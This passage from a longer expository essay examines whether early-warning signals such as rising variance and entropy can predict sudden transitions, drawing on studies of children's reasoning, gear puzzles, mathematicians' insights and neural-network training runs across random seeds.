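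Many abrupt changes come without this warning. A kick to the table can knock the marble out of a steep bowl that was never flattening. If the bowl flattens very quickly, the marble has no time to start wandering. Zeng (2024) notes that warning signals can also fail when the record is too short or too noisy. A model in the supplement to *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions* (Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues) changes state because of random events, with no rise in variance beforehand. False alarms are possible too, because a bowl can flatten and then deepen again, or flatten during a smooth change with no jump.

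### Eight signs of a sudden change in children

In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar applied this kind of reasoning to Piaget's stages. They used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes in conditions can produce sudden changes in a system. From it they took eight signs that a change in a child's thinking is truly sudden. Their main example was conservation. The illustrations in the table are invented.

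| Sign | How it might appear in conservation |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A child goes from failing nearly every problem to passing nearly every one |
| Two clusters of scores | Most children score near the top or near the bottom |
| Unstable middle | A child with a middling score soon moves to one end |
| Hysteresis | A child who starts answering correctly on easy problems continues to do so on problems he or she used to fail |
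| Divergence | Two children who begin almost alike end up giving opposite answers |
| Oversized response | A slight change in the problem greatly changes a child's answers |
| Slow recovery | After a misleading hint, a child takes unusually long to return to his or her usual answer |
| Unusual variance | A child's answers or reasons change more than usual from one problem to the next |

Of these signs, only oversized responses, slow recovery and unusual variance could help a teacher, because they can appear while a child is still failing. The jump, the two clusters and the unstable middle show that a change is sudden, but not that it is about to happen.

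The signs that a change is sudden are also easier to look for. In 2001 Brenda Jansen and van der Maas reported two clusters of scores, and some hysteresis, on Siegler's balance scale. They used problems with equal weights, one placed further from the middle, and gradually increased the difference in distance before reducing it again. Some children began to consider distance only when the difference was large, then continued to do so when it was small. This is good evidence of two distinct ways of thinking, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the switch.

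Slow recovery is much harder to measure in a child. With ten weekly sessions and a true correlation of 0.37 from one session to the next, a researcher's estimate would typically be off by about 0.3, making all but the largest changes hard to detect. A week between sessions may also be far too long. If a child recovers from a misleading hint within minutes, the correlation from one week to the next will be near zero however unstable the child's understanding has become. Researchers need to observe learners often enough to track the fluctuations in their thinking.

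### Discovering how gears turn

The psychologists Damian Stephen and James Dixon tried to do this with gear puzzles. A solver sees a still picture of interlocking gears and the direction the first one will turn, and has to predict the direction of the last. *De-sync* describes how people start by copying the motion of each gear with their hands. After a while they notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so they can alternate along the chain. Some then find an even quicker rule. The last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even.

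In a 2009 paper, Stephen, Dixon and Isenhower studied how people go from tracing the gears to alternating. According to *Increase in Mutual Information During Interaction with the Environment Contributes to Perception*, they recorded the motion of the solver's finger. In another 2009 paper, Stephen, Boncoddo, Magnuson and Dixon studied the discovery of the odd–even rule and recorded solvers' gaze 60 times a second.

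Both papers calculate entropy from movement instead of from strategies. In the eye-movement study, the researchers took the direction of each small gaze movement and looked for moments when the pattern of directions nearly repeated an earlier one from the same puzzle. They counted several such moments in a row as one run, then calculated the entropy of the run lengths. Two runs of four steps each would give an entropy of zero, while three runs of three different lengths would give 1.58 bits.

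Stephen and colleagues interpret higher entropy as more disorder. They expected it to rise as the old way of solving the puzzles broke down, and to fall as a new one formed. But this measure of entropy doesn't always rise with disorder. Eyes that moved completely at random would rarely repeat a pattern for long, so nearly all the runs would be very short and the entropy would be low. A rise therefore shows that the movements have changed, but doesn't by itself show that they have become less orderly.

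Of the 33 students in the eye-movement study, 22 discovered the odd–even rule, typically around the 20th of 32 puzzles. They had already been getting 84 per cent of the puzzles right, so they mainly gained a shortcut, as children do when they discover the min strategy in addition.

Over the six puzzles before a discovery, entropy tended to rise and then fall. The researchers compared these puzzles with the six before every other puzzle, including those attempted by students who never found the rule. The rise and fall was significantly sharper before discoveries (p ≈ .03). The shape of the curve also helped predict whether a student would discover the rule on the next puzzle (p ≈ .03).

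This result comes closer than most to meeting the test for a sign of readiness, because the researchers measured entropy before the discovery and also tested simpler measures. A student's accuracy, speed and number of eye movements on the previous puzzle did not help predict discovery, and including them hardly changed the effect of entropy.

The result rests on only 22 discoveries. The analysis involved many choices, such as how close two patterns had to be to count as a repeat and how many earlier puzzles to include, and different choices might have given a weaker result. The researchers had found the same rise and fall in the study of hand movements, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But both studies came from one group using similar methods, and neither shows how well the curve would predict discoveries by people whose data the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

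### Adding disturbance

Stephen, Dixon and Isenhower also ran an experiment that made the task less predictable. According to *All the Right Noises*, half of the participants saw every gear puzzle in the same place on the screen, while the others saw the puzzles in random positions. Both groups eventually found the shortcut, but the random-position group found it sooner.

Unlike recordings of eyes and hands alone, an experiment of this kind can show that disturbance helps cause discoveries. Such an effect fits the comparison with a marble in a bowl, which escapes sooner when the bowl is shaken harder. In the standard theory, the average wait grows roughly in proportion to e^(2h/σ²), where h is the height of the rim and σ² is the strength of the shaking. If 2h/σ² is 6, doubling σ² reduces the exponent to 3 and makes the wait about 20 times shorter.

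However, noise can push people out of an old strategy even if that strategy is still stable. The experiment therefore supports the idea that noise can cause the switch, but not that the old strategy was already becoming unstable. A more ordinary explanation is also possible: tracing each gear may be more awkward when the puzzle keeps moving around the screen, which gives people more reason to look for a quicker method.

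### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Finger and eye movements can be recorded as numbers, but much of what people do when they think hard is a series of separate acts, such as writing an equation and then pointing at a diagram. In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for instability in records of such acts.

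Researchers filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards in their own departments, on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose median score is often zero or one out of 120. A coder who did not know the hypothesis noted each time a mathematician turned to a different piece of writing or drawing on the board, or added a new one. The coder recorded 4,653 of these shifts over 14 sessions. The main analysis covers 12 of the sessions, in which six mathematicians each attempted the same two problems. A second coder noted each time a mathematician voiced a sudden insight, with words such as "aha" or "ohhhhhh, I see". This happened 24 times in the 12 sessions, which lasted about four hours in total.

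The researchers measured how unpredictable each shift was by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability given the shifts of the previous minute. Suppose that in the last minute a mathematician has turned away from a graph five times, four times to an equation and once to a table. If the next shift is to the equation again, five of the six shifts have gone that way, and the surprisal is 0.26 bits. The surprisal is 1.58 bits if the next shift is to the table, and 2.58 bits if it is to a triangle that the mathematician has never turned to from the graph. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next shifts.

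One mathematician had drawn a line representing an interval of numbers, and she usually looked from it to a nearby list of numbers. About 30 seconds before an insight, she instead turned from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board. That shift had a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of 3.16 bits.

Across the 12 sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 bits just before an insight, 1.25 just after, and 1.07 at other times. The difference is statistically significant but small. An average of 1.07 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 48 per cent, and 1.23 bits to about 43 per cent. Surprisal began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician voiced the insight, peaked shortly after it and then dropped sharply.

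In both studies, behaviour changed in the minutes before a discovery, but only in the gear study had it started to settle by then, with entropy already falling. The time scales are similar, since the gear students took about 19 seconds per puzzle, or about two minutes for six puzzles. The results could differ because the studies date discoveries differently or because their measures capture different things.

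Tabatabaeian and colleagues tested whether the mathematicians' pace could explain the increase before insights. Moving around the board faster puts more shifts into the one-minute window, which changes the probabilities. The researchers made 500 shuffled versions of the data, keeping the times of the shifts and the number of shifts to each piece of writing but randomising their order. The real increase was larger than in most of the shuffled versions (p = .03).

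Mathematicians may go through long predictable and unpredictable spells for reasons unrelated to insight, and some of the 24 insights may have fallen in unpredictable spells by chance. Shuffling the order of the shifts destroys those spells, so the shuffled data can't show how often this would happen. A better check would keep the shifts in order and move the insights to random times in the same session.

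### When the signal should appear

The researchers also built a simple model to show why surprisal might rise before an insight. In the model, a person's understanding U ranges from 0 (total misconception) to 1 (perfect understanding) and changes at the rate

γ(1 − U)² / (0.01 + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U),

plus a little random noise. The part after the minus sign pulls the person back to the initial misconception. The part before it is the drive towards a new idea, and γ sets how strong that drive is. Below about γ = 0.26, the model has a stable confused state. Above that value the confused state disappears and understanding jumps towards 1. The table shows what happens to the confused state as γ rises, calculated from the equation and the formula for the marble's variance.

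| Drive (γ) | Resting level of understanding | Pull back to it (k) | Variance compared with γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 4.1 |

In the model, U is hidden but affects what the simulated mathematician does. Each simulation starts with two random sets of probabilities for moving between pieces of writing, one for total confusion and one for full understanding. At intermediate levels, the mathematician follows a mixture of the two. In 24 simulated sessions, surprisal rose from 0.75 to 0.86 bits just before the insight, which resembles the real data.

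Tabatabaeian and colleagues also worked out when the method should apply more generally. It requires a hidden quantity that varies continuously and affects what people do. They conclude that when this quantity fluctuates more, behaviour will often become harder to predict, but not always. If a confused person already turns from one thing to another at random, a glimpse of the right idea could make their behaviour more orderly.

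The model also allows another explanation for the rise, because the resting level of understanding increases well before the jump. Suppose that a totally confused mathematician turns from a graph to an equation 90 per cent of the time and to a table 10 per cent of the time, and that these figures are reversed for one who fully understands. At U = 0.11 the mixture is 81 to 19, with an entropy of 0.70 bits. At U = 0.42 it is 56 to 44, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. Behaviour becomes less predictable even though U does not fluctuate around its resting level, because the mathematician is partway from one habit to another.

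The rise in surprisal would still be a useful warning, since it comes before the jump, but it would not be good evidence of critical slowing down. For that, researchers would have to show that as an insight approaches, mathematicians take longer to return to their usual pattern after a disturbance, such as an interruption.

### Frustration, searching and the choice of window

Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings* reports that it is unclear whether a forming idea led the mathematicians to make new connections or whether they got frustrated, went looking for connections, and found an idea. In the second case, they may have looked around the board for anything that might help. Tabatabaeian and colleagues discuss both possibilities and add that mathematicians may deliberately switch from using one idea to exploring others.

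Frustration that builds up over a session can't explain the result, because surprisal didn't increase significantly with time, but bursts of frustration that tend to end in an insight still could. In terms of the marble, a frustrated search is more like harder shaking than a flatter bowl. The search might lead to an insight, and even be a good predictor of one, without the old idea weakening beforehand.

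The same question applies to the gear puzzles. A student who suspected there was a quicker method might look over the gears in unusual ways before settling on the odd–even rule. The researchers found that speed and accuracy didn't predict the discovery. This is some evidence that students hadn't got stuck, but a student can search for a better method without slowing down or making mistakes.

Asking people what they were thinking would help. Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician who wasn't involved in the blackboard study, told Scientific American that he would like to see its statistics combined with detailed interviews.

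The choice of time window seems to matter less. The results held when the researchers repeated the blackboard analysis with windows up to a third shorter or longer than a minute. In an earlier paper, *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), they instead compared each shift with every previous shift in the session. With that window, surprisal rose steadily through the session, by about 0.06 bits a minute, but it was still higher than expected in the minute before an insight.

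However, the 2022 paper used the same 12 sessions and 24 insights, so it is a check on the method and not a second test of the claim. The researchers also already knew that surprisal was higher before insights when they presented it as an early warning signal in 2025, so the theory needs a test on new recordings.

The 2022 paper also reports that 3.5 per cent of shifts in the minute before an insight involved a new piece of writing, compared with 7.4 per cent at times away from an insight. The mathematicians were adding less to the board and making new connections between things already on it. It would be useful to check how much surprisal adds to this simple count when predicting insights.

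The timing of the insights is uncertain too. People may have an idea some time before they say "aha", especially if they stop to check it, so some of the unpredictable shifts just before the exclamation could result from the insight. A delay of a few seconds seems likely, but it would have to be more than two minutes to explain the whole rise.

An exclamation also doesn't prove that the idea was right. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people about the straightest paths on curved surfaces, and 34 reported a "Eureka" experience. These experiences were associated with real learning, which suggests that such moments are usually worth predicting, though there may be more false leads in a hard proof than in a geometry lesson.

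### How often the alarm would be wrong

Scientific American reports that Tabatabaeian imagines a computer that tracks someone's mouse or eye movements and avoids interrupting when an insight is near. How well this would work depends on how often behaviour becomes unpredictable without an insight following. The main blackboard paper compares averages and doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The simulated sessions can't provide a realistic rate, because γ always rises past the critical value, so every session contains an insight.

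False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose each of the 24 insights has a two-minute lead-up and none of these overlap, so that the lead-ups take up 48 of the 245 minutes. Suppose also that the alarm goes off in 60 per cent of those minutes and 40 per cent of the others, a fairly large difference given how close the averages are. It would then go off in about 108 minutes, and an insight would follow within two minutes in only 29 of them, or 27 per cent.

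Surprisal was also about the same just after an insight as just before one, so the alarm wouldn't be able to tell whether an insight was about to happen or had just happened unless it detected the mathematician saying "aha."

The gear researchers included puzzles that were not followed by a discovery, as well as the 11 students who never found the rule. This is better than looking only at what came before discoveries, but they too compare the average shapes of the curves and don't count how often a rise and fall in entropy was followed by a discovery. Discoveries were also rare. They came on the 20th puzzle on average, so students had roughly 600 chances to find the rule and made at most 22 discoveries. If entropy rose and fell before 70 per cent of discoveries and before 20 per cent of the other puzzles, a discovery would follow about 12 per cent of the time that this pattern appeared.

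Researchers could measure the real figure by setting the alarm threshold on one group of people and then applying it to another, without knowing when or whether anyone in the second group made a discovery. They could compare the alarm's hits and false alarms with those of a simpler rule, such as predicting an insight whenever a mathematician has stopped writing anything new.

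## Differences between training runs with different random seeds

Unlike a child's development, a neural network's training can be repeated from the start with only the random seed changed. Researchers can therefore test whether runs that begin to give different results are about to change abruptly.

### When every run makes the same jump

Suppose that each run's accuracy on a task jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at its own moment, and that a fraction F of the runs have jumped so far. The average accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.8F. A run that has jumped is 0.8(1 − F) above this average, and a run that hasn't is 0.8F below it. The variance across runs is therefore

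F × 0.64(1 − F)² + (1 − F) × 0.64F² = 0.64·F(1 − F).

| Fraction of runs that have jumped | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The spread across runs stays at zero until the first run jumps, so it can only help predict jumps in the remaining runs, and only if those runs resemble the ones that have already jumped.

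Even then, the spread gives no information beyond the average accuracy, m, because the variance is (m − 0.1)(0.9 − m). An observer would learn just as much by noticing that one run had succeeded.

The spread is harder to interpret if some runs never jump. Suppose six of ten runs jump and the other four never do. The standard deviation rises to 0.39 and stays there. An observer can't tell from this value whether the other four runs are late or will never jump.

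### How closely runs agree on timing

A jump in one run is most useful as a warning if the other runs jump a little later. If all the runs jump together, the warning comes too late, and if their timing varies enormously, the first jump is a poor predictor of when the next will happen.

Researchers have measured variation between seeds in grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on problems such as adding two numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by 113. Kataria defined the grokking time as the first step at which accuracy on unseen problems passed 95 per cent, and ran each of ten combinations of settings with five seeds. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8 per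 cent of its average, and at most 18 per cent.

If grokking times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 per cent, the first of five runs will grok about 9 per cent earlier than average. For a network that usually groks after 50,000 steps, that gives about 4,700 steps of warning. But someone who had already trained five runs to the end could use their average to predict when a sixth would grok, without watching the spread. That prediction would typically be off by about 9 per cent.

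The 18 per cent figure came from a combination near the boundary of grokking, where chance differences between seeds can determine whether a network groks within the 150,000 steps allowed. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but if all ten combinations varied by the same amount, the largest estimate would usually be about 13 per cent. The extra variation near the boundary is therefore probably real. It may be an underestimate, because a run that fails to grok in time has no grokking time to include.

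A large spread can thus show that the settings are near a boundary, but not that a run is near a jump. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained to prefer some answers over others. The setting β controls how strongly this training keeps a model close to its original behaviour. On a logic test, the variance across five seeds peaked at β = 0.006, where runs with identical settings could end up with opposite results. This is useful for choosing β, but it doesn't show when during training a particular run will change.

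### Induction heads and the abilities that depend on them

The timing of induction heads varies less between runs. These are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with three seeds in each of six configurations, and the heads emerged at close to the same time across seeds.

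They could also predict the timing before training started. The predicted number of updates to the weights is

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of text passages in each update and C is the length of each passage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. The size of the model made no significant difference.

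Predicted and observed timing had a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens. But even a formula that predicted the same number of updates for every model would produce a strong correlation, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which varied enormously.

The evidence for agreement between seeds is also limited. Three runs are very few for estimating a spread, and Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens in the later part of training. With 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge at about 400 million tokens, where differences of several per cent between seeds would be hard to detect.

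Specific abilities can vary much more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with many publicly available checkpoints. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Every run of the two largest models learned to do this, though at different times, while some runs of the smaller models never did.

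The ability appeared when several attention heads, which control what information a model takes from earlier in the text, learned the right patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. The result helps explain why the timing is partly random, but the method can't predict the jump because it uses patterns from after the jump.

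These results don't necessarily contradict the close agreement on induction heads. Aoyama's group measured a general copying mechanism on random sequences, whereas Baherwani's group recorded when a model's most likely answer to one particular prompt became correct. The mechanism may form at a predictable time even if the time when a model first uses it on a specific problem is unpredictable.

The model's probability for the correct answer stayed very low before the jump. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a brief rise could have gone unnoticed, but the published results show no sign of a long one.

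### When the results split into two groups

When results vary across seeds, the runs may differ slightly from one another or may have split into two separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training far more runs than usual.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that failed and one that did well. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have concluded that the ability appeared suddenly at a certain size.

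The peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the probability the model assigned to the correct digits, so they weren't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

They found a similar split in a language model with about half a billion weights. To avoid training it from scratch 80 times, they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to new random weights and continued training. The training text included some multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When these made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some runs still scored near zero while others reached at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice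 questions and models that had not. The distribution of overall training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had only one peak across the runs, so it did not reveal the split.

In the addition experiment, two peaks appeared at model sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. This is a kind of early warning, since a few successes among small models suggest that larger ones will succeed more often. But the warning is about larger models, and seeing it takes many runs. If 5 per cent of runs succeed, ten runs have only a 40 per cent chance of including a success, and it would take 45 runs to raise that chance to 90 per cent. A researcher could also get the warning from the best score without calculating the spread, because it comes from the successful runs themselves.

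### Differences that come before the scores change

Comparing the probabilities that models give to every possible answer can reveal differences between runs that are all still failing. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, a 2025 paper, measures the similarity of runs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent, another gives it 10 per cent, and both put the rest on the same wrong answer. Both models are wrong, but the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.10 bits.

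Researchers can also compare the weights. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts a sequence of observations into a small number of states, to map the path each run took through training.

Across 40 runs of a network learning modular addition, the task in Kataria's experiment, some runs grokked thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. The fastest went straight from the starting state to the final one, while slower runs passed through one or two other states in between. The overall size of the weights fell moderately in the fast runs, and by either less or more in the slow ones.

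The fast runs' moderate drop is measured from the starting state to the final state, when they were already succeeding. The drop may therefore reflect success as much as precede it, so this difference between runs may not help predict grokking.

Hu and colleagues also estimated when a run had succeeded from the share of time it spent in each state. They called a state a detour if runs that spent longer in it succeeded later and other runs could skip it. But the length of a run's stay in a detour is known only once the stay has ended, and the researchers say they were not forecasting success from earlier checkpoints.

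Their work also suggests that the spread is not a fixed feature of a task. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same path, but runs took different paths after the researchers removed two features that make training more stable. Making the grokking networks more stable greatly reduced the delay between memorising and generalising.

### Fifty Pythia runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same mapping method to ordinary language models. They added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes. Performance was mostly stable across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model, seeds 3 and 4. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually poor scores.

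Two of the ten runs of the largest model scored far below the rest. They began to differ from the others long before their scores fell, entering one state too early and then never making the usual move to the next. Across all ten runs, the time spent in each state accounted for almost all the variation in final scores (R² = 0.99). With so few runs and two such low scores, however, the high R² may mainly show that the states separate those two runs from the other eight.

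Van der Wal and colleagues could not predict final scores from only the early part of a run. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84 per cent of the run. A difference between runs can therefore appear before performance changes without being a useful predictor. Researchers might recognise the early difference more easily in new runs now that they know what to look for, but this would need testing.

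*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that seeds 3 and 4 were also unusual in the divergence between final checkpoints. Because this comparison uses the finished models, it doesn't show how early anyone could have detected this.

Agreement between the runs on individual answers reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers think the early agreement arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. Children's errors on matrix problems also became more varied, but before they found the right strategy. The models' answers diverged while accuracy was already improving, so the divergence is better evidence that learning is under way than that it is about to begin.

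### A simulated conservation task

In *Computational Modeling of Variability in the Conservation Task*, Richardson, Forrester and colleagues trained small networks on the problem Siegler had given to five-year-olds. Each network received the length and density of two rows of counters, before and after someone changed one of them, and the type of change (adding counters, removing them, spreading them out or pushing them together). It then had to output which row had more counters, or that both had the same number.

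In ten runs of the standard network, average accuracy on new problems rose from 36 to 62 per cent between the 100th and 200th pass through the training problems. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation across runs was about 6 percentage points before this rise and 15 afterwards. The simple formula would predict this increase, but the two measurements don't show whether the spread started to grow before accuracy did.

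Richardson and colleagues then changed the network or its training to see which kinds of difference affected the shift.

| Change | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|
| More units in the hidden layer | Earlier and slightly larger |
| Three hidden layers instead of one | Two smaller shifts, starting later |
| Lower learning rate, so that weights change less at each step | Smaller and more gradual |
| Hidden units that respond less sharply to their input | No shift |
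| More input units for the type of change | Little difference |
| Training only on small numbers of counters | Little difference |

The networks with less sharply responding units finished with average accuracies of only 28 to 38 per cent. Just before the shift, the standard networks scored 36 per cent on new problems and 45 per cent on the training problems. A score in the thirties could therefore come from a network that was about to improve or from one that never would. A group containing both kinds would develop a large spread in scores because of a permanent difference between the networks, so the spread wouldn't mean the weaker ones were about to catch up.

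The results depend on the task. In a related simulation of the balance scale, the training problems and their representation did change how the network developed. The simulated conservation task is also much simpler than the one a child faces, because the child has to work out what the experimenter is asking as well as what happened to the counters.

### Why differences between learners can mislead

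Using the spread between runs to study what happens within one run assumes something close to ergodicity. A process is ergodic if observing many individuals at one moment gives the same statistics as observing one individual for a long time.

In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in children's cognitive development. Parts of their analysis use test scores generated by a statistical model, but two of their studies provide direct evidence from repeated tests of real children.

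In one study, 313 children took tests of attention, memory and reasoning three times, a year apart. Those who improved more than expected in the first year were not especially likely to do so in the second. Across the four kinds of ability, the correlations between the two years' changes ranged from −0.06 to almost exactly zero. Measurement error would push these correlations towards zero, but the children's scores were fairly stable, so the tests were measuring something consistent. This fits the idea that rapid improvement is a temporary state more than a lasting trait, though it doesn't show what comes before the improvement.

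In the other, 155 children aged five to seven practised three attention tasks over 30 sessions. Children who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.46 when Demetriou and colleagues looked at how each child's scores moved together from session to session. It fell to 0.25 after they removed each child's overall trend, changes shared by all the children in a session, and the tendency for one session's score to resemble the last. Random errors matter more when comparing one child's sessions than when comparing children, so they could account for part of this gap. Even so, a researcher who had compared only the children would have overestimated how closely the three skills rise and fall together within a child.

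Variation between learners and variation within a learner can move in opposite directions. In another of Zhao's experiments, language models trained to turn statements into questions could learn either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler one that failed on the test sentences. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, so the larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another.

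The spread between runs could provide a real early warning in one situation, when all the runs become unstable at about the same step and researchers track a continuous quantity instead of whether each answer is right. The runs could then behave like many marbles, each in an identical bowl, with all the bowls shaken equally and flattening at the same rate. If the bowls flatten slowly, the spread across the marbles at any moment will be about the same as the spread of one marble's positions over time, so it will rise before any marble escapes.

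Lasting differences between runs would make the signal harder to see. In the earlier marble example, flattening the bowl raised the variance tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. If the centres of the bowls also differ, with a variance of 4, the total only doubles, from 4.5 to 9. Differences in timing would weaken the signal further, because only some of the bowls would be nearly flat at any moment. Researchers can remove the lasting differences by comparing each run with its own recent average, but they are then measuring fluctuations within a run, which they can detect without other seeds.

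## Fluctuations between the checkpoints of one training run

Several things can fluctuate between the checkpoints of a single training run. The simplest is the loss. Another is the network's answers to a fixed set of questions, which can change a lot while the score stays the same. If a network gets 20 of 100 questions right at two checkpoints, it may have given the same answers both times, or it may have gotten a completely different 20 right, in which case at least 40 answers changed. Wilkinson saw the same contrast in partly correct children. Researchers can also track internal measurements, such as the weights or the correlations between neurons.

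### How training settings change the fluctuations

Training moves each weight downhill on the loss in small steps. If a weight is at a distance w from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the slope is hw. Each step usually uses only a sample of the training data, which adds random noise with standard deviation s to the slope. The step subtracts the learning rate η times this noisy slope from w, which leaves (1 − ηh)w minus η times the noise.

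Once the variance has settled at some value V, another step must leave it unchanged. This means that V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s², and solving for V gives

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)).

This is the marble's variance, adjusted for finite step size. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derive it, along with versions for other training methods, in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives a step-by-step proof. The table uses s = 1, and its last two columns use η = 0.1.

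| Curvature (h) | Variance, η = 0.1 | Variance, η = 0.05 | Correlation one step later | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.90 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.003 | −0.90 | 0.5 |
| 19.9 | 0.50 | 0.003 | −0.99 | 5 |

Flattening the valley from h = 1 to h = 0.1 raises the variance almost tenfold, as it did for the marble. But halving the learning rate roughly halves the variance in both valleys, and researchers often change the learning rate during training. Momentum, a common setting that carries part of each step into the next, also affects the variance. By Liu's formula, a momentum of 0.9 raises the variance at h = 1 from 0.053 to 0.51, about as much as flattening the valley does. So training settings can make fluctuations grow or shrink even when no new ability is approaching.

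The last two rows show a different kind of instability. When ηh is above 1, each step overshoots the bottom, and as ηh approaches 2 the variance grows without limit. The variance is the same at h = 0.1 and h = 19.9, though the first valley is nearly flat and the second is almost too steep to hold the weight. A researcher could tell them apart by the correlation between steps, because the weight drifts slowly in the flat valley and swings from side to side in the steep one.

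The loss is a poor indicator of a flattening valley. The average extra loss, hV/2, hardly changes as h falls from 1 to 0.1, because the weight's wider swings offset the gentler slope.

Even the weights may not fluctuate more in a flatter valley. Liu and colleagues also consider noise whose variance is proportional to the curvature, which they describe as a crude but common approximation to the noise from sampling data. If s² equals h, the weight's variance falls slightly, from 0.053 to 0.050, as h falls from 1 to 0.1. The weight would still recover more slowly, taking 69 steps instead of 7 to get halfway back to the bottom, but a researcher would need closely spaced checkpoints to see this. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, like most of Pythia's, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would be almost zero in both valleys.

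### Early oscillations in the loss

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, proposed that oscillations early in training could be used to predict which networks would later grok. They trained small networks on problems such as modular addition, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. They removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the variance of what was left. Across the combinations, the pattern of early oscillation resembled the pattern of accuracy on unseen problems after 10,000 steps.

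Each training step used all the training examples, so noise from sampling the data can't explain the oscillations. Notsawo and colleagues link them to steep directions in the loss, where a step can overshoot. The oscillations are therefore closer to the cases in the bottom rows of the table than to a flattening valley.

The comparison included networks that hadn't grokked by the end, but the researchers didn't set a threshold for an alarm, so there is no false-alarm rate. They report that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading directly to grokking. The networks also differed in learning rate and weight decay, and those two settings might predict grokking just as well as the loss does. The researchers also counted every network that came to solve unseen problems as having grokked, even without a long delay.

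Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, has since used these oscillations as one of the baselines in a benchmark of 466 grokking runs. Howe notes that this baseline was designed to predict whether a network will grok, not when. On one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no forecaster that could keep false alarms to 5 per cent. The difficult cases were networks that built much of the right internal structure but couldn't generalise. They showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before grokking.

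### Whether the order of two updates matters

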